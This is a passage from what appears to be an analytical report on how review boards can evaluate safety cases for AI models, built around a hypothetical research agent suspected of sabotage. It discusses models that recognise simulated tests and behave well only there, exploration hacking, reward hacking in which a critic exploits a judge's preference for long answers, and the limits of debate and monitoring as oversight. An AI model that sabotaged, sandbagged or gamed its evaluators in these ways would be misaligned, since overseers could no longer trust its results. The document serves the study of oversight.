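Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each model misses 30% of flaws. If their errors are independent, three models will all miss a given flaw only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that no model can detect a fifth of all flaws, and that each model independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each model still misses 30% overall, but three together miss just over 20%, and adding more models can't bring that below 20%.

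In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that didn't exist, and a single test disproved it. This was one of three documented cases in which the agents agreed unanimously on a wrong finding. They may have agreed because they were trained on similar data. *Refute-or-Promote* concludes that argument between agents catches errors in reasoning but not in fact, and it adds a separate testing stage for factual errors.

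Jiang and colleagues prove that adding reviewers to a panel quickly reduces the random variation in its average score. Their proof assumes that the reviewers are independent, and it shows only that the panel's verdict approaches the verdict its models would give on average, which may be wrong. In their own panel, the extra reviewers added little. o3 alone raised concerns about 38.4% of the papers with overstated improvements, and all three models together raised concerns about 39.5%.

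Choosing a reviewer from a different family than the drafting model seems sensible. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, but accepts that a model may overlook the faults its own family tends to produce. It recommends several agents, possibly based on different models, but doesn't measure how much this helps. The near-zero agreement in *LLMs as Judges* doesn't settle the question either, because models can disagree without finding different real flaws. A board could test several models on the same planted flaws and choose the pair with the fewest misses in common.

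Another reason to avoid reviewers from the drafting model's family is that models may prefer their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. They tested models that are now old on summarising news, so the size of the effect in a safety review is unknown.

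Switching model families won't necessarily remove a preference for good style, since all the families may share it. Zhang and colleagues inspected the text-only reviews by hand and found that the reviewer rewarded polished framing and honest-looking negative results without checking the experiments behind them. We can't tell from the fabricated papers how much the polish helped, because the team had no plainly written fabrications to compare them with. Rewriting every draft in plain language would be an easy precaution here too.

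### Noticing weaker evidence without changing the conclusion

A reviewing model may describe a problem correctly and still approve the argument. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) studied this in *DERELAB* with puzzles about made-up things, so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. A puzzle might state that Kitylus normally glow and that Bo is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that Bo glows, then withdraw the conclusion when told that Bo is an exception. After each new fact, the model was asked whether the conclusion held and then whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it.

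In puzzles of this kind, when a fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time. But it withdrew the conclusion in only 20% of these cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in less than 4%. GPT-5-mini showed almost no bias toward keeping its conclusions in simpler puzzles about categories and their members, so the failure depends on the task.

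The puzzles are very different from real safety arguments, and the team didn't test people on them. In everyday language, a weakened conclusion may still be probably true, but the puzzles count it as defeated. The order of the questions also matters. The models gave their verdict before they labelled the new fact, and when asked for the label first, most of the models tested that way became worse at both tasks. Gemma-4-31B's share of correct labels fell from 97% to 26%.

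Extended reasoning helped much more. Without it, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its conclusion than on facts that defeated it. Reasoning cut that gap to less than one point, so a board should let a reviewing model reason at length before it answers.

Models sometimes revise their estimates when they see new evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When the evidence improved, it lowered its estimate in 87–92% of cases, by about 12 points for subtle changes and 26 for strong ones. The model gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which may make small revisions easier. A board could similarly ask a reviewing model for the strongest claim the evidence supports instead of whether to accept the draft.

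The most useful test of a reviewing model may be to change the evidence and see whether its verdict changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes such a test for agents that analyse biological data. Researchers kept, withdrew or reversed the evidence and checked whether the agents' answers changed accordingly. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 41% on a measure that required their answers to follow the evidence. Model judges often kept rewarding the old answers. Hiding gene names made the agents respond more to reversed evidence, which suggests they had been relying on prior knowledge.

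For Model M, the board could leave the draft unchanged and prepare a second set of files in which the transcripts show sabotage in ten tasks. If the reviewing model approves the draft with both sets of files, its original approval doesn't depend on the transcripts. Hiding the names of the developer and the model might also help, as hiding gene names did.

### Detecting who wrote the draft

Software can sometimes tell whether a person or a model wrote an assurance case. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained classifiers on the text of the claims and the links between them. They report an F1 of about 0.94 for distinguishing human cases from GPT-4o's. This is only slightly better than the 0.92 a classifier would score by always answering "GPT-4o", because the test set contained 61 cases by GPT-4o and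 only 11 by people. The best classifiers reached 0.98, but GPT-4o had added the links to its cases in a separate step for this study, so the classifiers may partly have detected that procedure.

Ikhwantri and Marijan say the method doesn't assess whether an argument is logically valid. Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a draft gives no evidence about whether its argument is sound. A perfect detector would correctly attribute the hand-written self-driving case to people, but the case would still contain an unrealistic accuracy requirement.

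## Debate between models before a judge

When a model reviews a draft, people still have to work out which of its criticisms are right. In a debate, another model answers the criticisms and a judge decides between the two models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model only for winning.

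Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Most assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it prefers.

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A judge may recognise a flaw they would never have found themselves once someone points it out. Suppose an argument has ten premises, each resting on ten more, and so on for six levels. That makes a million basic claims, too many to check. If one of them is false and the opponent knows which, the opponent can pick out the faulty premise at each level, and after six steps the judge has only one claim to check.

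*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might work. The debate narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one step in that function, and finally to whether the program uses the version of a library that the documentation describes. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program.

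### A short debate about Model M

The restated draft for Model M lacked support for the premise that M is no more likely to sabotage a real task than a simulated one. The review board could ask two models to debate whether the developer's files support that premise. One model would defend the premise and the other would challenge it, and both could read the files.

The defender says the developer copied the 400 simulated tasks from real requests by its researchers, so M had no reason to treat them differently. The challenger replies that every simulated task runs in a folder called *sim*, and quotes a line from the transcript of task 212 in which M lists the folder's name. The defender accepts this but points out that M never mentions the name in its written reasoning. The challenger answers that a model can use a clue without writing about it, and that nobody has run the tasks under another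 folder name.

A board member can find the line in transcript 212 in a minute, whereas searching all 400 transcripts for such a clue might have taken days. The line shows that M could have recognised the simulation, but neither debater can settle from the files whether it did, so the premise remains unsupported. In a consultancy, the board might have heard only the true and reassuring point that the tasks were copies of real requests.

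Suppose the developer renames the folder, reruns 50 tasks and finds no sabotage. The defender now has a better case, but the sabotage rate could still be as high as 5.8% after 50 clean tasks, and M may have other clues. If the defender wins this time, the board learns that this challenger found no convincing objection, but a better challenger might have found one.

### What the experiments found

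The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Their arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

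Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate did better when the debaters could quote from a story the judge couldn't see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) contrast two 2024 studies that used models as debaters. Khan's team hid the evidence from the judge and found that debate helped, while Kenton's team let the judge see everything and found weak or no effects.

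Three later studies measured judges' accuracy before and after they got help: *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the table, the first figure in each pair is the judges' accuracy without help.

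| Study | Questions | Judges | What only the debaters had | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Disputed claims about COVID-19 | 68 people | Reference sources to cite | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and the invented language Lojban | 192 people | No hidden text | 55% → 73% (one argument for each side, then a chat with the model) | 55% → 69% (open, the chat alone) |
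| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies | People without expertise | No hidden text | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | No hidden text | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.2 | No hidden text | 85% → 90% | Not tested |

Rahman and colleagues chose half their judges for mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half for sceptical ones, and used GPT-4o as debater and consultant. Judges with mainstream beliefs had a final accuracy of 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. For sceptical judges the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

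Consultancy did badly in this study because the consultant was wrong about half the time. The breakdown of the sessions implies that judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right, but only 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges had kept trusting consultants to the same degree, a consultant that was right in more than about 70% of sessions would have beaten debate. The study's comparison therefore makes debate look better than it would if most drafts were sound. But for a safety review the 37% matters most, because it measures how often judges reach the right answer when the argument they hear is wrong.

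### Judges who already know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues used a model that answered 75% of questions correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time. In their first study, all participants could question the model freely, and half first read one argument for each answer. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and neither group was more accurate than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Safety reviewers need this kind of help most, but the finding still needs a test planned in advance.

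In their second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned $15 extra for each correct answer. Half the participants also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

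Another ten people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working without the model is better, but the study suggests that people who read a confident answer before doing their research can end up looking for evidence to support it.

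The board reviewing Model M is in a similar position, because it has usually read the developer's conclusion before any debate begins. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy". To reduce the conclusion's influence, the board could appoint judges who see only the disputed premise and the files, and ask them to record a view before the debate starts.

### People and models as judges

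In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant increase. But they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may be chance. They also finished only 9 points above the people who had heard a consultant.

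Combining several people's separate votes raised accuracy to 63%, or 65% when confident votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. A board could therefore collect its members' written verdicts before they talk to each other.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though possibly by chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

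Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge could see the problem, the solution and the arguments. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In these pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often under debate than under consultancy, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about equally often.

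For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked less when a critic took part, and tended to summarise the criticism instead. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they treat these conditions as a hypothesis. A board can test both on planted flaws before relying on a debate.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The board could start with one critique of each important step and run a full debate only where the developer disputes that critique.

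### What happens as the debaters get better

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the judge and the debaters. On most of the question sets they tested, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. They then estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when a trusted model oversees one 400 Elo points stronger, compared with 9–14% for three other oversight games. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one lost.

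The comparison is encouraging, but failing almost half the time is far too often for a safety decision. The estimated success rate also falls when the model under oversight is stronger still. Recchia and colleagues add that the questions didn't get harder as the models improved, so a stronger judge may simply have known more of the answers. No judge will already know whether Model M will commit sabotage.

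A well-written case is also a poor sign that its author believes it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the team recorded four models' views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had the models debate them. The models won more debates when they argued for their own view. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the ones that went against the view of the model that wrote them higher in quality, especially for clarity and relevance.

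The questions had no right answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. Its results suggest that a judge who rewards clear writing may favour the side the debater doesn't believe. It also found that speaking second was a significant advantage. A board can remove that advantage by having both models write each round's statement at the same time.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a way to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model acted as judge, rewarding the solutions it considered correct. Without a critic, the solver came to optimise for the judge's approval, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% with direct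 rewards for correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. A board that repeatedly uses the same critic and rewards it for successful objections could have the same problem.

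### Why a text to quote helps so much

Many of the positive results come from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. One quotation can then settle a question, and if a debater lies about the text, the opponent may quote the real passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

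Knowledge that the judge lacks can play the same role as a hidden text. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their human judges, but Claude Opus 4.5 could draw on facts about the technologies that most people don't know. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so a debate had less room to improve their accuracy.

Debaters can quote files as evidence on some of a safety argument's claims. If the developer ran the probe on only 40 of Model M's tasks, the challenger can quote the log that shows this. A debate may also bring out the few lines that matter in the 400 transcripts when the board doesn't have time to read them. But no file records how Model M will behave in next year's research, and neither debater knows. The judge can only compare two guesses about that premise, and may choose the one that sounds better.

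Debate is most useful for disagreements the judge can settle by looking something up. The board can ask each debater to finish by naming the one fact that would change its answer and where to find it. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, the board has no reason to declare a winner and can ask the developer for a test that would produce it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers.

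A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The debater splits the range of possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of the intervals must contain a factor, but nobody has published an efficient way to find out which. The opponent has to guess an interval, and the dishonest debater splits that one into ten as well. After six rounds, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed the right interval every time, and the judge sees an opponent who can't find a mistake.

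A long safety argument can have a similar weakness without anyone intending it. Suppose a case for Model M depends on 200 independent claims, each of which has a 99.5% chance of being true. The probability that all of them are true is only 0.995^200, or about 37%. Yet any claim that the challenger attacks is almost certainly true, so the developer will win nearly every exchange even though the argument as a whole is probably unsound.

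According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the original proposal allowed a judge to treat one debater's failure to refute the other as reliable proof that the other was right. Obfuscated arguments make that inference unsafe.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so they lose the advantage of focusing on one small part.

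### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later method keeps the zooming in and changes what each debater has to do. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true. They then repeat these steps:

1. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

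After the last round, a person judges the remaining basic claim. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly identified whether the estimate was too high or too low.

In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the factor without knowing which one does. The prover can't find the factor either, so it will probably pick an interval without one, where the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. After another similar round, the error is about 1 point and the prover earns almost nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because the prover has to show where the estimate is wrong.

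The method can't accept every true argument, because it requires arguments to be stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have only a limited effect on its conclusion. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

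Suppose a conclusion follows if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of its *n* premises, one wrong premise overturns it, so *ρ* is *n*.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a simpler procedure. The challenger can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. If a debater claims that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion when most don't, at least a quarter of the studies it cites must fail to support it. Eleven random checks will then expose the lie about 96% of the time. But if a conclusion needs all of 99 premises and one is false, eleven checks will find the false premise only 11% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes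 95 checks. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure limited to asking people for their verdicts on particular questions can do substantially better.

This kind of debate saves the least checking on the deductive steps that Assurance 2.0 asks for in safety arguments, because those steps need every subclaim and the side-claim to be true. A board can still check every premise of an argument as short as Model M's. For a long chain of steps, it would do better to ask for several independent lines of support than to rely on a debate to find the weak step.

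Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it uses. For Model M, that rules out any subclaim about future behaviour that nobody can answer. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a step, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't cover a particular one. Li and colleagues' procedure removes this limit because honesty is the best strategy on each question.

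Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. That is the safer error, but it will frustrate a developer whose argument is sound but unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Its original authors, who specialize in debate, missed the error, and three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed it.

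### What a debate-based safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses these ideas to outline a safety argument for an AI research agent inside a company. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute. As with Model M, the worry is sabotage. The developer trains the agent through debate to be honest and keeps training it while it works. The argument depends on four claims.

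| Claim | Meaning for Model M | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. | M isn't holding back good arguments. | The developer can rule out exploration hacking. |
| Debaters that play this well make few errors. | M's answers are mostly honest. | Obfuscated arguments don't win, and people judge the basic claims reliably enough. |
| The error rate stays low in use. | M stays honest on new kinds of task. | Training continues during use. |
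| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. | A few false results do little damage. | The setting is low-stakes. |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counter-argument, to keep people from learning about it. Its record would then look like the best it could do. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training the opponent further to see whether the model's score falls, but they don't yet know how to rule it out.

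The experiments with human judges are relevant to the second claim. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people were right 58% of the time after a debate, which is too low to support a safety case. Those judges lacked expertise and judged whole debates, whereas in the sketch people judge only the small claims left at the end. People may well do better on those, but a developer would have to measure their accuracy on claims from its own field. Errors that most judges share would be the most harmful, because training would teach the model to exploit them.

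The fourth claim matters more than it may seem, because a 1% error rate allows 100 bad results in 10,000 tasks and doesn't limit which tasks they are. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a setting in which the greatest loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small. Their agent runs its experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back a report, and the developer resets the data centre.

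Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Even if the first three claims held, the fourth might fail for Model M, whose proposed work includes experiments on the safety of later models. A single false result could lead the developer to release a dangerous system, and resetting the data centre wouldn't undo that. The board might accept this kind of argument for routine coding but still refuse to let Model M test its successor.

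## Weighing the evidence together and deciding

Suppose the board reviewing Model M has checked and confirmed every result in the draft. M completed 400 tasks, two people graded each one competently, the probe ran on every transcript, and the outside testers had the right version for two weeks. The draft can still be mistaken where it combines these results, in the line "The agreement between all three gives strong grounds for confidence."

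The results from the tasks, the probe and the testers all come from the same test environment. If M can recognise that environment and behaves well in it, all three results will be clean whether or not it would sabotage real research. Together they would then be little stronger as evidence than any one of them alone.

### What a likelihood ratio measures

To judge how much a result should change its mind, the board has to compare how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio does this for a claim *C* and a piece of evidence *E*:

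likelihood ratio = P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

Let *C* be the restated claim that M sabotages fewer than 1 real task in 130. A saboteur is a model that breaks this limit. If a saboteur behaved the same way in simulations as in real tasks, it would complete 400 simulations without graders flagging any sabotage less than 5% of the time. An honest model might do so 95% of the time, since graders sometimes mistake an accident for sabotage. E1 then has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. But a saboteur that can often recognise simulations might pass 60% of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence for or against *C*, even if it took months to produce.

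Assurance 2.0 uses the logarithm of this ratio, a measure that Bloomfield and Rushby trace to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. They separate the weight of the evidence from confidence in the claim because people can be confident for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Nimrod's reviewers believed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so their confidence after the safety case did not show how much the safety case had contributed. To use the ratio, reviewers must also imagine that the claim is false, which the draft gives them no reason to do.

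Reviewers who dislike guessing probabilities can use words instead. On one scale that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, "confident" stands for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. A board member who would be confident of a clean result from an honest model and surprised by one from a saboteur gives E1 a ratio of 9. If the member would be neutral about a clean result from the saboteur, the ratio is only 1.8.

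### Three results with one assumption in common

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose the board starts at odds of 9 to 1 that *C* is true, and each of the three results has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the results are independent, the odds become 9 × 19 × 19 × 19, or 61,731 to 1, which leaves a 0.0016% chance that *C* is false. If the same three results all depend on one shared assumption, the second and third add nothing. The odds are then 171 to 1, and the chance that *C* is false is 0.58%, about 360 times higher.

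Most real evidence lies somewhere in between. The correct ratio for E2 takes E1 as given, so it compares the probability of a clean probe result for an honest model and for a saboteur *that has already passed the 400 tasks*. The next table assumes that some saboteurs recognise the test environment and pass everything as easily as an honest model. Each result still has a ratio of 19 on its own.

| Share of saboteurs that recognise the tests | Ratio for E1 | E2, given E1 | E3, given both | Combined ratio | Chance of error |
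|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 19 | 19 | 6,859 | 0.0016% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 14 | 3.2 | 879 | 0.013% |
| 1% | 19 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 99 | 0.11% |
| 5.3% | 19 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.58% |

If 1% of saboteurs can recognise the tests, the two weeks of outside testing add almost no evidence. More tests in the same environment wouldn't help either, because the combined ratio can't rise above 100.

How independent the results are can change the decision. Suppose the board thinks that wrongly accepting M would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. It should then accept only if the chance of error is below about 0.1%. The draft easily meets that threshold if the results are independent, but narrowly misses it if 1% of saboteurs recognise the tests. The starting odds matter too, so the board should write them down. A board member who starts at even odds would put the chance of error at 0.015% if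 the results are independent and 5% if they are fully dependent.

All of these figures concern the limited claim. Even if that claim were certain, the sabotage rate could still be 0.75%, or 7,500 tasks in a million, because 400 clean tasks can't rule out that rate.

### Finding what the evidence has in common

Bowkis and colleagues make this problem the second half of their case against relying on automated alignment research. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the true risk is much higher, even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

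They name three sources of such correlation. Agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rewarded them in training. Human reviewers share biases of their own. Humans and agents alike also rely on the same research methods and concepts. For Model M, the same language model may have written the simulated tasks, the grading instructions and the analysis of the probe. If so, a single misunderstanding of "sabotage" could affect all three.

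Groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, so checking the results in pairs is not enough. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that did not account for this possibility fails at the same time. Fewer papers would be easier to combine, but if an agent picks them, the board has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

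Debate doesn't solve the problem either. It splits a claim into subclaims that together entail it, so correct verdicts on the subclaims give a correct verdict on the whole. Evidence about M doesn't combine that way. Even if two models debated each of the three results and the judge reached the right probability every time, the board would still have to know how much the results overlap. A debater could propose the overlap as a separate claim, such as "a model that recognises the test environment would pass all three". That should help with dependencies that somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues call for new procedures to handle the rest.

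The board can check its list of defeaters for assumptions that several branches share. It listed "M can tell simulated tasks from real ones" only under E1, but that defeater also belongs under E2 and E3. When a defeater fits under several branches, the board should discount all of those branches together.

Anthropic's August report judges unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", a verdict that could depend heavily on whether its four subclaims are independent. Suppose the two "unlikely" subclaims each mean a probability of 20% and the two "somewhat unlikely" ones 35%, and that each figure is what an undecided reader would conclude from that subclaim alone. If the four were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four shared the same weakness, it would stay near 20%. The report lists among its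 limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the subclaim based on the alignment assessment is weaker, and probably so is the one based on earlier models, since much of what Anthropic knows about those models also comes from tests.

Better evidence for M would be a result that a saboteur would struggle to produce even after passing the simulations. Bloomfield and Rushby use probability theory to show that new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Another 400 clean simulations would add little, because the earlier ones already lead us to expect them. It would be stronger evidence if people independently redid a random sample of real work that M had already completed and found nothing wrong.

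### Whether to calculate a total

It is easy to combine the evidence wrongly, even with a formula that turns a whole safety case into one number. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 proposed formulas by changing the examples that each method's own inventors had published, and every one could be made to give implausible results. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the study, five of the methods used Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other), five used other formal theories of evidence, and two used something else.

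Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they use probability where they should use logic. They first ask whether an argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. They point out that even then, oddly, deleting a premise can raise the calculated confidence. When a conclusion needs all of its premises, their method multiplies the confidence in each premise to get the confidence in the conclusion. Suppose the board is 99% confident in the count of M's clean tasks, 95% confident in the graders and 60% confident that M behaves the same way in real use. The product is 56%, but it rises to 94% if the author deletes the last premise.

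A drafting model that had learned to produce high confidence scores would soon start using this trick. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the deletion leaves a step that no longer follows, so a reviewer who checks soundness first will catch it. That is a good answer if the reviewer does check soundness first. Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a more cautious calculation that adds the doubts (1%, 5% and 40%) and leaves 54% confidence. They stress that the absolute values mean little and are useful mainly for comparing arguments.

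In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a safety case arguing that a frontier AI model lacks the ability to help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so improved the safety case. To make the estimates repeatable, they used only language models as the experts in a Delphi panel, where each expert gives a separate estimate with reasons, reads the others' reasons and then revises the estimate.

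A panel of models is useful because anyone can rerun it, read every reason and see which premise most affects the estimate. But the models may share blind spots, so their agreement can mean little. If five models each put the chance that M behaves the same in real use at 90%, the board may have learned only that models tend to give that estimate. The models' reasons may be more useful than their estimates, particularly any that a board member hadn't considered.

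The calculations for Model M deserve the same suspicion, since nobody measured the 19 or the 9 to 1. The board can use them to find which assumption the decision depends on, but not to establish that the risk is 0.11%.

### Evidence from before the model was finished

The three results for M also all come from tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think this is typical of safety cases for frontier AI and consider it a basic mistake. Developers argue that a system is safe because they couldn't find problems when it was ready to deploy. The researchers write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

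They want safety cases to run from the start of development until the system is retired. In their worked example, the argument about each hazard covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. An argument written only at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving decisions already made.

Aviation illustrates how much the earlier evidence contributes. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show this. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. Engineers with good prior grounds for 95% confidence that a design has no critical faults can expect roughly ten times *n* further hours without a failure. By the same reasoning, M's 400 clean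 tasks alone give about an even chance that the next 400 will be clean, while similarly justified prior confidence in M could extend that to 4,000 tasks.

That prior confidence is hard to get, because AI developers know much less about how a training decision affects a model than aircraft engineers know about how a design decision affects the finished aircraft. Anthropic's report includes a subclaim about the training of these particular models, but it rates misalignment from that source only "somewhat unlikely", a weaker conclusion than it draws from testing. Even a modest amount of this kind of evidence would be valuable, because it would fail for different reasons than the tests do. Feakins and colleagues are right that drafts like Model M's lack it, but they don't show that developers can yet produce enough of it to base a safety case on.

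### METR's reviews of a real risk report

Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter is a good example of outsiders weighing a whole argument. They agreed that the risk was low, but for different reasons, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of likelihood ratios, a reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence of low risk, because the methods would probably produce much the same result if the risk were higher.

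Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have given the monitoring too much weight and had no way to discover the mistake. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

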